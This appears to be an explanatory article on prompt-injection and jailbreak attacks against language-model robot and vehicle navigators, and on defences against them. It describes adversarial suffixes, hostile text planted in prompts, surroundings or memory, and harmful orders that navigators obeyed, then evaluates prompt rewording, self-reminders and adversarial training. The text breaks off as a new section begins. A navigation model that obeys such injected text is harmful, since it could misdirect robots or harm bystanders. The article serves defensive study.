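# Defending language-model navigation systems against adversarial prompt attacks

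## How language models navigate, and where hostile text gets in

A language-model navigator uses a large language model, or a model that also processes images, to choose the moves of a robot, drone or vehicle. A person gives a route in ordinary language, software reports what the sensors pick up, and the model picks the next move. Anyone who can get text into the model's input therefore has some chance of steering the machine. In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the attacker places text in the input so that the model follows it instead of its real task. Engineers have proposed defences at almost every stage from the typed instruction to the machine's movement, and judging them requires some knowledge of each stage.

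The research behind these systems is called vision-and-language navigation, the task of following a written route description through a real or simulated place using camera images. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the field's first benchmark in real buildings, Room-to-Room (R2R). It pairs 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words, with 7,189 paths through panoramic photographs of 90 buildings. The paths average 10 m, and a run succeeds if the navigator stops less than 3 m from the goal. People succeeded in 86.4% of test runs and the paper's model in 20.4%.

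*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods now exceed 85% success in simulated buildings that are new to them. Across ten real scenes, however, a method that relied on an ordinary colour camera succeeded 22% of the time, against 61% in simulation, while a system that separated route planning from motor control reached 51%. Because navigators still fail often without an attack, it is harder to measure an attack's effect.

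### One navigator, step by step

*VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a navigator of the same name that follows written directions through Google Street View. Its language models are now old, but its design is still good to learn from because the language model receives only plain text.

VELMA works with two datasets, Touchdown and Map2seq. *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) provides 9,326 examples of English directions through city streets, each with a description of where to find a hidden object at the end. Its environment links 29,641 Street View panoramas of lower Manhattan into a graph. *Generating Landmark Navigation Instructions from Maps as a Graph-to-Text Problem* (Schumann and Riezler, 2020) introduced Map2seq, which has 7,672 instructions. Workers wrote them from a map that showed points of interest but no street names, and different workers checked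 them by following them in Street View. Map2seq routes start with the navigator facing the right way, so scores tend to be higher than on Touchdown.

Before the first move, a language model (GPT-3 in the original experiments) lists the landmarks that the directions mention, such as a blue bench or a black fire hydrant. It finds an average of 2.7 landmarks per instruction. Schumann and colleagues labelled 50 instructions from each dataset by hand and found that the model made few mistakes. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious landmarks, was 96.3 out of 100 on Touchdown and 99.6 on Map2seq.

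Then a loop begins. At each position VELMA cuts five views out of the panorama, from left through straight ahead to right. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, compares each view with a caption naming each landmark. Some kinds of landmark get high scores everywhere, so VELMA standardises the result:

z = (CLIP score − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that landmark's scores over about 20,000 panoramas from the training area. A landmark counts as visible if its z is above 3.5. The results are sensitive to this cut-off, and at 3.0 the system misidentified an HSBC branch as a Bank of America.

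A template turns the findings into short sentences, for instance that there is a blue bench on the left. It also reports intersections, which VELMA takes from the street graph and not from the camera. VELMA adds these sentences to the end of a growing prompt, and the language model chooses the next action. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Secure Are Large Language Models (LLMs) for Navigation in Urban Environments?*, who attacked VELMA, write the choice as

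a(t+1) = argmax P(a | x(t))

where a ranges over five actions: forward, left, right, turn around and stop. P(a | x(t)) is the probability that the model assigns to the word for action a as the next word after the prompt x(t), and argmax means that VELMA takes whichever action has the highest probability. (Schumann and colleagues number the same choice a(t).) The prompt at step t is

x(t) = (d, n, o(1), 1, a(1), …, o(t−1), t−1, a(t−1), o(t), t)

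with d the description of the task, n the directions, o(i) the observation sentences at step i, and a(i) the action VELMA took there. The commas stand for nothing more than joining one string to the next.

In an example from Schumann and colleagues, the directions start with a blue bench that should be on the right. In the first observation, the bench is on the left, and the model outputs "turn around". In the next, the bench is on the right, and the model outputs "forward". A full route takes about 40 such steps and about 200 camera views.

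### Why this design is exposed

The system is vulnerable because it joins orders and observations into one text input, and every part of that input can shift the probabilities of the five actions. No separate channel marks n as an instruction from the owner and o(t) as only a description of a street corner. A conventional route planner that accepts a pair of coordinates does not have this problem, because coordinates cannot contain a command.

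Limiting the output to five words ensures that the robot can execute every command, but the command can still be wrong. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same order to move forward may be safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A chatbot filter can look for content that is harmful anywhere, but whether a robot's command is harmful depends on where the robot is.

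Where hostile text enters also determines how many decisions it can affect. The directions appear in x(t) at every step, so a hostile string in them can affect all 40 or so decisions, while one in the observation at step 12 can affect that decision and every later one.

A single wrong turn affects every later decision. It puts the navigator on a street the directions don't cover, where the expected landmarks are missing, and the history in the prompt no longer matches the route. The effect is large even without an attacker. With LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023, VELMA made 48.3% of key decisions correctly on Touchdown and 57.7% on Map2seq, but completed only 2.1% and 3.2% of routes. Similarly, if a route requires five independent decisions and each has an even chance of being right, all five will be right about 3% of the time. An attacker who wants the trip to fail may need to cause only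 one wrong decision.

Navigators can learn to recover from some of their own mistakes. When Schumann and colleagues trained VELMA on routes that included its own errors, its completion rate on test routes rose by 2.9 percentage points for Touchdown and 7.5 for Map2seq. In some runs, VELMA walked past a place where it was unsure whether to stop, reached a landmark that meant it had gone too far, and came back.

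### Where the text enters

The operator's instruction is the most direct route for hostile text. Wen and colleagues attacked VELMA by adding an adversarial suffix to the instruction, a string placed at the end of a prompt to make the model choose wrongly. Route completion fell with every language model they tried. VELMA's landmark extractor also uses the instruction, so hostile text there can change what the navigator looks for as well as where it goes.

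The system prompt, which a developer writes to set up the model (d in the formula), comes before the instruction. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested misleading phrases in both the system prompt and the instruction in *NavTrust*, a benchmark of how navigators handle bad input. An outsider would usually find the system prompt harder to reach, but text planted there could affect every route and every user, whereas a corrupted instruction affects one trip.

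Hostile text can also come from the surroundings. VELMA is almost fully protected from this because its observation sentences can name only landmarks already in the directions, so the wording of a shop sign never enters the prompt. Many newer navigators lack this accidental protection. Wang and colleagues describe a shift towards large vision-language models, which take in the camera image, including any writing in view. *CHAI* (2025) showed that printed text could influence a robotic vehicle.

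Hostile text can outlast a trip if it gets into the system's stored state. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory poisoning" for corrupting an agent's store of past experience, and lists repeated unsafe behaviour as the result. VELMA builds a new prompt for each route, so hostile text disappears when the route ends. A robot that keeps notes, maps or summaries between jobs may keep the hostile text too.

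### What the attacker knows

Studies describe attackers as white-box or black-box. In the usual sense, which Huang and colleagues follow, a white-box attacker can access the target's inner workings, including the model's weights and the robot's programming interface, while a black-box attacker can only send input from outside. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and might know which language model the robot runs but not how its motor controllers work. White-box tests come closest to the worst case, and black-box tests usually better reflect what a stranger could do.

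The terms "white-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers. Wen and colleagues call an attack white-box when they made the suffix on the same language model that the navigator runs, and black-box when they made it on a different one. Jiang and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the hostile text is in the system prompt, whether or not the attacker has seen any weights. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) assume a black-box attacker who still knows a good deal about the target, enough to build a simulator that matches its overall architecture, input and output formats, and general behaviour.

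Attacks also differ in whether they are adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence they have to defeat. A defence tested only against attacks that predate it has passed an easier test than one that has withstood adaptive attacks.

### Sent astray, obedient to harm, or merely confused

In a hijacking, hostile text sends the robot somewhere other than where the operator wants it to go, or stops it from going anywhere. The attacker in *PINA* tries to do this by keeping the navigator from its target and making its path worse. The operator is the victim, and the robot's ordinary performance drops.

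A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to carry out a harmful request it should refuse. In *BadNAVer*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 harmful orders for navigators, in four groups: physical harm, invasion of privacy, damage to property and misleading behaviour. One order is to wait outside an occupied bathroom and watch. Three open models of the time acted on these orders, even without any disguise, in 85.5% to 94.3% of simulated runs, which suggests that safety training for chat had carried over poorly to movement. A jailbroken navigator may follow its route perfectly, so its success rate will not reveal the jailbreak, and a defence that makes the robot follow its instructions more closely will not prevent one.

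Noise involves no adversary. Jiang and colleagues blurred and blacked out camera frames, degraded depth readings, rewrote instructions in a friendly or formal tone, and capitalized some words and masked others. Mild image faults such as lens flare or poor focus cut success by about 6 to 7% on average. These tests are useful to anyone deploying a robot, but they are weak evidence about security because nobody chose the noise for the damage it would do. Only hijacking and jailbreaks count as prompt attacks.

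Altered camera images are a borderline case of prompt attack. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) adds patterns that resemble fog or dust on the lens, tuned to disrupt navigation, and reports attack success rates between 49.70% and 87.30% on three navigators. The robot goes astray just as it would in a hijacking, but the attack contains no text, so a defence that inspects only text cannot detect it.

### How studies keep score

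| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Success rate (SR) | Share of runs in which the navigator reaches its goal, in R2R by stopping within 3 m |
| Oracle success rate | Share of runs that pass close enough to the goal at any moment |
| Navigation error | Distance from the final position to the goal |
| Trajectory length | Distance travelled |
| SPL | Success weighted by path length |
| nDTW | How closely the path matches a reference path, in shape and order |
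| sDTW | The same, with failed runs scored as zero |
| Remote grounding success | Share of runs that reach the goal and identify the right object there |
| Task completion (TC) | VELMA's success rate: stopping at the target or one node away |
| Shortest-path distance (SPD) | Length of the shortest route from the stopping point to the goal |
| Key point accuracy (KPA) | Share of correct decisions at key points of the route |
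| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked runs that fail by the criterion the study sets |
| Performance retention score (PRS) | Average share of undisturbed performance that survives corrupted input |

SPL comes from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, the recommendations of a working group that wanted one main number for comparing navigators:

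SPL = (1/N) Σ S(i) · ℓ(i) / max(p(i), ℓ(i))

N is the number of runs. S(i) is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓ(i) is the length of the shortest route, and p(i) is the length of the route the navigator took. If the shortest route is 10 m and the robot reaches the goal after 20 m, the run scores 10/20, or 0.5. If a second run fails, it scores 0, and the average over the two is 0.25. The working group also insisted that a navigator signal its arrival, so a run that passes the goal without signaling scores 0.

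*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that SPL ignores turning on the spot and penalises small deviations more on short routes than on long ones. Scores from datasets with very different route lengths are therefore not comparable. SPL also doesn't account for danger. A robot that fails by halting on a tram line scores zero, the same as one that fails by halting in a corridor. The 2018 working group did suggest counting collisions and similar infractions as a supplementary measure.

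Papers sometimes use the same name for different measurements. Schumann and colleagues count the start, the intersections and the target as key points, while Wen and colleagues count only intersections. Both report a shortest-path distance of 21.8 and a task completion of 10.0% for VELMA with GPT-4 on Touchdown, but key point accuracy is 56.1% in the original paper and 38.7% in the later one, probably because the definition changed. Liu and colleagues define navigation error as the largest gap between the actual and the reference path, rather than the distance left at the end.

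The definition of attack success rate varies most. Li and Jiang count an attack as successful when the navigator completes a route with clean images and fails it with altered ones. Lyu and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeed and have a language model grade the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. *PINA* uses mission failure as its criterion, with a threshold set at five standard deviations of SPL. Its two navigators show why an attack success rate means little without the clean score. One never failed without an attack, so Liu and colleagues treated any deviation as a complete failure, and the attack success rate came to 100%. The other, run with GPT-3.5, had an SPL of only 14.30 out of 100 before any attack.

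The performance retention score of Jiang and colleagues builds the clean score in:

PRS = (1/K) Σ m(k) / m(0)

where m(0) is the success rate or SPL on clean input and m(k) is the same measure under the kth of K kinds of corruption. Averaging has a price. A navigator that shrugs off four kinds of corruption and collapses completely under a fifth still scores 0.8, and an attacker would choose the fifth. A feeble navigator can also score well: one that succeeds in 10% of clean runs and 9% of corrupted ones retains 0.9.

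### Where a defence can stand

Defences can act at any stage between input and movement. Before the navigator receives an instruction, a second language model can clean it, and designers can limit how much influence text from the surroundings has. Extra wording in the prompt can direct the model towards the parts that matter for the route. Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on inputs designed to make it fail. A guardrail is a component outside the navigator that checks its input or plan and can block or change it. Once the model has produced a plan, a guardrail can compare it with safety rules, and a collision check can stop movement whatever the prompt contained. A layered defence puts several of these checks at different points so that one can catch what another misses. An adaptive defence changes after deployment, or is repeatedly retrained, as new attacks appear.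 The information available to a check depends on its stage. A filter on the instruction can examine hostile text but usually has no view of the street, while a collision check monitors the street without reading the text, so it will allow a safe drive to the wrong address.

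## Rewording the prompt to resist hostile text

The easiest way to defend a navigator is to reword its prompt, because the engineer doesn't need to retrain the language model, access its weights or add a second model. Wen and colleagues proposed such a defence in February 2024, in the first study of how hostile text affects language-model navigators on city streets. They measured how much adversarial suffixes harmmed VELMA, the Street View navigator, and then tried to undo the damage with three styles of prompt. Their language models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores come from an early generation of navigators.

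### What the suffixes did

Wen and colleagues used two open models, LLaMA and Vicuna, to generate suffixes, which they added to the instructions of six versions of VELMA. Four versions used an off-the-shelf model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA or LLaMA-2) with two complete example routes in the prompt. The other two used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further trained on navigation. VELMA-FT trained only on correct routes, while VELMA-RBL also trained on its own mistakes.

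The trained versions navigated far better than the others without an attack, so their completion rates had further to fall. On Map2seq, a suffix made on LLaMA cut VELMA-FT's task completion from 38.5% to 3.8% and VELMA-RBL's from 42.5% to 11.4%. On Touchdown, VELMA-RBL fell from 24.5% to 3.9%, barely above the untrained GPT-3.5 version's 3.0% under the same suffix. Training on its own mistakes did not consistently protect VELMA-RBL. Compared with VELMA-FT, it lost a larger share of its completed routes on Touchdown (84% against 62%) and a smaller share on Map2seq (73% against 90%).

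An attacker often won't know which language model a robot runs, so it matters whether a suffix made on one model works on another. Suffixes made on Vicuna reduced the number of routes the two trained navigators completed by between 51% and 73%, but Vicuna is a LLaMA model with extra training, so this was transfer between closely related models. The results with OpenAI's models are better evidence of transfer. A suffix made on LLaMA cut task completion with GPT-3.5 from 6.2% to 3.0% on Touchdown and from 7.5% to 3.5% on Map2seq. With GPT-4, which Wen and colleagues tested only on Touchdown because of the cost, completion fell from 10.0% to 3.8%, and the share of correct decisions at intersections fell from 38.7% to 17.8%. The average distance left to the goal hardly changed, from 21.8 to 22.2, probably because VELMA with GPT-4 already failed on nine routes in ten and the attack couldn't make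 those failures much worse.

Some of the percentages printed in the paper overstate the damage, so the scores themselves are a safer guide. Wen and colleagues report that correct decisions fell by 49.49% for GPT-3.5 on Touchdown, but a fall from 39.6 to 24.8 is 37%. The printed figure would fit a clean score of about 49, perhaps from an earlier run.

The results also don't include a run that replaces the suffix with harmless text of the same length. Irrelevant text in a prompt can distract a language model, so any added text might have caused part of the damage.

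The attack also worked on a second system, LM-Nav, in which GPT-3 extracts the landmarks from the instruction, CLIP matches them to camera images, and a third model, ViNG, drives the robot. When Wen and colleagues added a suffix generated using LLaMA to the instructions, the success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in a small environment and from 0.8 to 0.3 in a large one. The names EnvSmall-10 and EnvLarge-10 suggest ten instructions in each environment, so successes would have fallen from eight to one and from eight to three. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first drop but a more plausible one for the second.

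LM-Nav uses its language model to list landmarks, not to choose moves, so the adversarial suffix must have worked by corrupting that list. A defence that rewords only the request for the next action would not protect the landmark step. Wen and colleagues tested their defence only on VELMA.

### Three ways to reword the prompt

Wen and colleagues call the defence Navigational Prompt Engineering (NPE). Before the language model chooses an action, a function f reorganizes the prompt:

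a(t+1) = argmax P(a | f(x(t) + s))

As before, x(t) is VELMA's prompt at step t and a ranges over its five actions; s is the hostile suffix. The defence aims to direct the model towards the words that matter for the route, so that the suffix has less influence on the choice of action. Because f receives the prompt with the suffix already in it, the defence doesn't need to find the hostile text, and it doesn't remove it.

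The three forms of NPE all come from earlier work on getting language models to reason better:

- **Step-by-step reasoning (NPE-CoT, for "chain of thought")** adds a sentence asking the model to think step by step. On complex problems this can improve answers considerably, without any worked examples.
- **Plan-and-solve (NPE-PS)** asks the model to divide the task into smaller ones and then carry them out. Its inventors wanted to reduce the skipped steps and misunderstandings that remained with step-by-step prompts.
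- **Role-play (NPE-RP)** has the model answer in an assigned role, which had also raised scores on some reasoning tests.

Nobody designed these techniques to resist attacks. The argument for using them as a defence is that a good prompt strengthens the model's reasoning, which should offset the weakening caused by the suffix.

### How much performance came back

Wen and colleagues report each gain as a percentage of the attacked score, so gains look largest where the attack left a score near zero. For example, they report a 463% improvement in task completion on Map2seq for VELMA-FT, a trained navigator. Its completion rate rose from 3.8% of routes to 21.4%, compared with 38.5% without an attack. (Their text also gives 463% for Touchdown, but their table shows a rise from 8.0% to 12.9%, or 61%.) The 700% gain they report for VELMA with LLaMA is a rise from 0.1% of routes to 0.8%.

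It is more informative to ask how much of the lost performance the defence recovered:

R = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

R is 0 if the defence has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean score. For VELMA-FT on Map2seq with role-play, R is (21.4 − 3.8) / (38.5 − 3.8), or 0.51, so the defence recovered about half of the score lost to the attack.

The table shows task completion for four versions of VELMA under suffixes made on LLaMA, with R in brackets. Both are percentages.

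| Navigator | Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Step-by-step | Plan-and-solve | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELMA with GPT-3.5 | Touchdown | 6.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 (47%) | 4.5 (47%) | 5.0 (63%) |
| VELMA with GPT-3.5 | Map2seq | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 (45%) | 4.3 (20%) | 4.0 (13%) |
| VELMA with LLaMA-2 | Touchdown | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 (14%) | 0.8 (21%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| VELMA with LLaMA-2 | Map2seq | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 (6%) | 1.0 (6%) | 1.1 (12%) |
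| VELMA-FT | Touchdown | 21.2 | 8.0 | 10.4 (18%) | 9.1 (8%) | 12.9 (37%) |
| VELMA-FT | Map2seq | 38.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 (7%) | 9.3 (16%) | 21.4 (51%) |
| VELMA-RBL | Touchdown | 24.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 (11%) | 5.5 (8%) | 12.8 (43%) |
| VELMA-RBL | Map2seq | 42.5 | 11.4 | 17.1 (18%) | 16.5 (16%) | 29.0 (57%) |

Rewording almost always helped a little. Across 30 combinations of navigator, dataset and prompt style, including those with the original LLaMA, task completion rose in 29 and stayed the same in one, while the share of correct decisions rose in all 30. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance. But completion never returned to its clean level, and most combinations recovered only a small share of what was lost. The best result for a trained navigator was on Map2seq, where role-play recovered 57% of VELMA-RBL's lost completion. GPT-3.5 recovered 63% on Touchdown, but this was a gain of only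 two percentage points.

Role-play was the best form for both trained navigators on both datasets. Over the six rows for GPT-3.5, VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL, it recovered an average of 44% of the loss, against 24% for step-by-step reasoning and 19% for plan-and-solve. But it was the worst form for GPT-3.5 on Map2seq. An operator has to choose a prompt before any attack, so a real deployment could not count on getting the best figure in each row.

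The two reasoning prompts may have done so little for the trained versions because VELMA outputs an action word straight away. A chatbot asked to think step by step writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the experiments followed the formula literally, VELMA could not do this. A navigator that writes out a plan before it moves might gain more from these prompts, or it might include the hostile text in its plan.

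The defence restored individual decisions better than whole trips. With role-play, VELMA-RBL's share of correct decisions at Map2seq intersections rose from 29.5% under attack to 65.1%, close to the clean 70.2%. The average distance left to the goal fell from 21.2 to 10.7, against 9.1 without an attack. The defence recovered about 87% of the loss on both measures, but only 57% of the lost task completion. This is partly because a single remaining error can ruin a route, and partly because a navigator can take every turn correctly and still stop in the wrong place, which the intersection score doesn't measure.

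### What the experiment left open

Wen and colleagues report no scores for reworded prompts without an attack, which makes the gains hard to interpret. A prompt that improves reasoning in general would raise the score under attack even if it did nothing to counter the suffix. If, for example, role-play raised VELMA-RBL's clean score on Map2seq from 42.5% to 50%, the attack would still lower the defended navigator's score by 21 percentage points, not the 13.5 calculated from the original clean score.

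The rewording could also make clean trips worse, especially for the trained navigators, which learned from prompts in a fixed format. Role-play raised VELMA-RBL's completion rate on attacked Map2seq routes by 17.6 points. If it lowered completion on clean routes by even one point, it would raise the average only if attackers reached more than about 5% of trips. An operator might accept a lower average because failures caused by an attacker can be more dangerous than ordinary ones, but would still need the clean-route score to decide.

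Wen and colleagues also don't report building new suffixes against the reworded prompts. They added suffixes made for the undefended task, so their attack was not adaptive. NPE may therefore have worked partly by accident, because an attacker fits a suffix to a particular prompt, and almost any change to the surrounding words may make it less effective. Testing a neutral rewrite, with no appeal to reasoning or roles, would have shown how much of the gain came from the change in wording alone. The transfer results count somewhat against this explanation, since a suffix that still works on GPT-4 can't depend entirely on the details of one model. But those results concern a change of model, so they don't show how well an attacker who knew the new prompt would do.

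Wen and colleagues call the defence preliminary and say that it moderately offsets the damage, which is a fair description of the scores. They also recommend adversarial training, which they did not try.

### A reminder before the instruction

The test in *PINA* is harder in one respect, because Liu and colleagues tuned their hostile text in advance on a simulated navigator. They attacked an outdoor drone system and NavGPT, an indoor navigator that uses a language model to make decisions. For comparison, they ran four simpler injections that needed no tuning.

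| Target | Attack success, simpler injections | Attack success, tuned text | SPL, clean | SPL, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT with GPT-3.5 | 18.75% to 50% | 75% | 14.30 | 3.56 |
| NavGPT with GPT-4 | 0% to 50% | 75% | 20 | 5.63 |
| Drone navigator | 62.5% to 84.62% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.01 |

(SPL for the drone navigator is on a scale from 0 to 1, and for NavGPT from 0 to 100.)

Three of the four simpler injections succeeded less often against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5. The weakest of them worked in a quarter of runs with GPT-3.5 but never with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tuned their text with GPT-3.5, yet it succeeded equally often against both models. A defence tested only with simple injections can therefore look effective even if it would not stop tuned text.

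Liu and colleagues then added a self-reminder, a technique from earlier work on protecting ChatGPT against jailbreaks. They began each instruction with a phrase reminding the navigator of its original goal, to strengthen that goal against the attacker's injected text. They tested this only on NavGPT with GPT-3.5.

With the reminder, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 68.8%, still well above the 50% that the best simpler injection achieved with no defence. SPL rose from 3.56 to 5.49, recovering 18% of the loss from the clean score of 14.30. Similarity to the reference path, measured by nDTW, rose from 29.96 to 36.08 against a clean score of 37.95, recovering 77% of the loss. As with VELMA, route-following recovered much more than success in reaching the destination. The navigator also travelled less, 6.13 on average against 9.13 without the reminder, so part of the nDTW gain may come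 from wandering less rather than from following the instruction.

Even the small fall in attack success, from 75% to 68.75%, may be based on very few runs. Liu and colleagues don't state how many routes they tested, but every NavGPT attack rate in their main comparison is a multiple of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, and so is the rate with the reminder. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that they used 16 routes, in which case the attack succeeded on 12 without the reminder and 11 with it. A larger multiple of 16 would also fit these rates, and two rates from tests of weakened versions of the attack, 69.25% and 72.90%, aren't multiples of one sixteenth. With 48 routes, the reminder would have prevented three successful attacks, which is still too few to show that it works.

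The reminder is fixed, although the paper calls this a test of "adaptive defense". Liu and colleagues don't report retuning the hostile text with the reminder in place, so an attacker who knew about it might do better than 68.8%. They also don't report how the navigator performs with the reminder when there is no hostile text, so how much it hurts performance on ordinary trips is as uncertain as it is for NPE.

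Neither defence alerts the operator to an attack, but a prompt can ask the model to report one. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a mobile robot with a security prefix in its prompt and measures how many of the injected attacks the language model identifies. A warning lets the robot stop and ask for help, while a navigator with only a reminder keeps going, misled to some degree.

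Both tests of rewording used models from 2023, but newer models still need a defence. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on navigators built on five models that process both images and text. They reported an average attack success rate above 90% and repeated the attack on a physical robot. They had attached the harmful orders to ordinary route instructions, so reminding the model of its original goal might have helped somewhat. Prompts that improve planning are a doubtful remedy because they could also help the robot carry out the harmful part of the instruction.

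## Training a navigator against a learned attacker

Unlike rewording a prompt, adversarial training changes the language model itself. *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial training on an older kind of navigator, a small recurrent network rather than a large language model. It is the closest existing experiment to adversarial training against hostile route instructions, although nearly all its scores for the trained navigator come from tests on clean instructions.

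### A game over one reward

Adversarial training can be set up as a game between two neural networks. The navigator N earns a reward r for approaching its goal, and the attacker A, which alters the instruction, earns −r. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Lin and colleagues write its solution as

r* = min_A max_N r(N, A)

where the navigator picks its behaviour to make r as large as possible and the attacker picks its alterations to make r as small as possible.

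*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies such a game to chatbots. One model writes prompts, another answers them, and a reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1, with scores of at least 0 counting as safe. In theory, if the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, every answer is safe. The paper adds that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

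A navigator can't have quite the same guarantee. A chatbot can always answer safely by refusing, but a robot can't reach its goal, however well it is trained, if an attacker can delete the directions altogether. A navigator's guarantee therefore depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) disputes the assumption that the game between attacker and defender is zero-sum, and gives each side its own reward. In navigation, a single shared reward suits a saboteur who only wants the trip to fail, but it is less suited to a thief who wants the robot delivered to a particular door and gains nothing if it merely gets lost.

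### How the attacker and the navigator trained

Lin and colleagues used a navigator that reads the instruction with one recurrent network and chooses moves with another. At each position, it receives 36 views of its surroundings and either moves to a neighbouring position or stops.

The attacker also works step by step. It sees the current view and the original instruction, and it must replace exactly one word. It may change only words for objects and places, and the replacement must be another such word from the same instruction, so "table" might become "stairs". It scores every permitted swap as

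p(j, k) = softmax(β(j) · γ(j, k))

Here β(j) measures how closely word j matches the navigator's current view, γ(j, k) is a learned score for replacing word j with word k, and softmax turns the products into probabilities. At the next step the attacker starts again from the original instruction, so the swaps don't accumulate.

The navigator earns 3 points if it stops close enough to the goal and loses 3 if it doesn't. Before that, it earns or loses 1 point at each step, depending on whether it has made progress. The attacker receives the same numbers with the signs reversed.

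Lin and colleagues also gave the navigator the task of naming the word the attacker had changed. The attacker tends to pick the word that matters most at that moment, so a navigator that can find the altered word has probably identified which part of the instruction applies to the current scene.

For R2R, the benchmark of indoor routes, training had four stages:

1. The navigator trained on ordinary instructions for 40,000 iterations.
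2. The attacker trained against that navigator for 10,000 iterations, while the navigator stayed fixed.
3. The two trained in turn for 40,000 iterations, switching every 3,000.
4. The navigator trained on clean instructions again for 200,000 iterations.

### Better navigation, mostly on clean instructions

Lin and colleagues report the success rate after each stage, in houses from the training data and in new ones.

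| Navigator | Instructions in the test | Success, familiar houses | Success, new houses | SPL, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | Clean | 58.7% | 48.0% | 45% |
| The same navigator | One word swapped at each step | 57.3% | 46.6% | 43% |
| After adversarial training | Clean | 62.0% | 49.6% | 46% |
| After clean tuning | Clean | 70.2% | 53.2% | 48% |

The attack did little harm. A typical R2R instruction has enough other words to make up for one that is wrong. Success in new houses fell by 1.4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues call this a significant drop, but the suffixes that Wen and colleagues later used on VELMA made the trained navigators fail on most of the routes they had completed without the attack.

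Adversarial training then raised success on clean instructions by 1.6 points, and the final clean stage added 3.6. The second gain is hard to credit to the attacker, because the final stage was five times as long as the first and the experiment has no navigator trained for equally long without the attacker. The nearest substitute is EnvDrop, an earlier navigator with the same architecture and training settings. Lin and colleagues list its success rate in new houses as 52%, against 53% for their own navigator. On a separate test set, EnvDrop scored 51% and theirs 52%, but EnvDrop stopped closer to the goal on average (5.23 m away against 5.53 m). Their navigator had a much larger advantage in familiar houses, at 70% against 62%, but a gain mostly limited to the training buildings is less useful to a robot's owner.

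The second set of experiments gives the method more support. In Navigation from Dialog History, the navigator reads a conversation between a person looking for a room and a helper who answers questions, and its score is how many metres closer it gets to the goal. The attacker could alter only the helper's last answer. Given only that answer, the navigator advanced 3.88 m in new houses, and the attack cut this to 1.95 m. On clean text, it advanced 3.90 m after adversarial training and 4.20 m after clean tuning. With the whole conversation as input, the four figures were 3.72, 2.29, 3.93 and 4.18 m. The attack did more damage here than on R2R, probably because a short answer gives the navigator fewer other clues.

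Lin and colleagues also compared their learned attacker with other ways of choosing which word to swap. All figures are for new houses, with the last answer as input.

| Attacker | Progress under attack | Clean progress after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 m | – |
| Random swaps | 2.15 m | 3.88 m |
| One learned swap, kept for the whole route | 2.23 m | 3.97 m |
| The word the navigator attends to most | 1.89 m | 3.67 m |
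| An existing attack on text classifiers | 2.10 m | 3.09 m |
| Learned attacker | 1.95 m | 4.20 m |

Random swaps did nearly as much harm as learned ones, but training against them did not improve the navigator's progress beyond the original 3.88 m. Training against the most damaging attacker made the navigator worse, as did training against the one borrowed from text classification. The damage an attack does is evidently a poor guide to its value for training. The learned attacker helped most, possibly because it was the only one that trained in turn with the navigator. The task of naming the altered word helped a little. Without it, progress after tuning was 4.08 m instead of 4.20 m.

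Adversarial training may have made the navigator much harder to mislead, but none of these figures measures that. Lin and colleagues attacked the navigator before adversarial training and report no score for attacking it afterwards. Their only evidence is a few pictures showing which words the trained navigator attends to when one word has been changed. In several, it concentrates on the words around the changed one and continues correctly. In others, it gets confused because two of the objects in the instruction are in view at once.

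The missing test matters more because the navigator's last 200,000 training iterations contained no altered instructions, so it may have lost some of whatever resistance it had gained. Testing this would have required running the attacker against the final navigator and, ideally, also training a new attacker against it.

Even a good result on that test would be weak evidence that the navigator can resist prompt injection. Handling swapped words means repairing faulty directions from context, while resisting an injected command means recognising that a clear piece of text has no authority over the navigator. The attacker in this experiment also rewrites the instruction at every step while watching through the robot's cameras, which few real attackers could do.

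Later training for robust route-following has taken a different approach. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a navigator try many routes and rewarded the better ones in each group. When they severely disturbed its movements early in a route, the trained navigator's SPL was 14.89 points higher than the original navigator's. This training helps a robot recover after it has gone wrong, whatever the cause, but it included no hostile text.

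### Teaching language models to ignore injected instructions

The best evidence on prompt injection comes from studies of language models that read documents, browse websites and call software tools. Sizhe Chen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of three papers that build on one another, the last of which uses full adversarial training.

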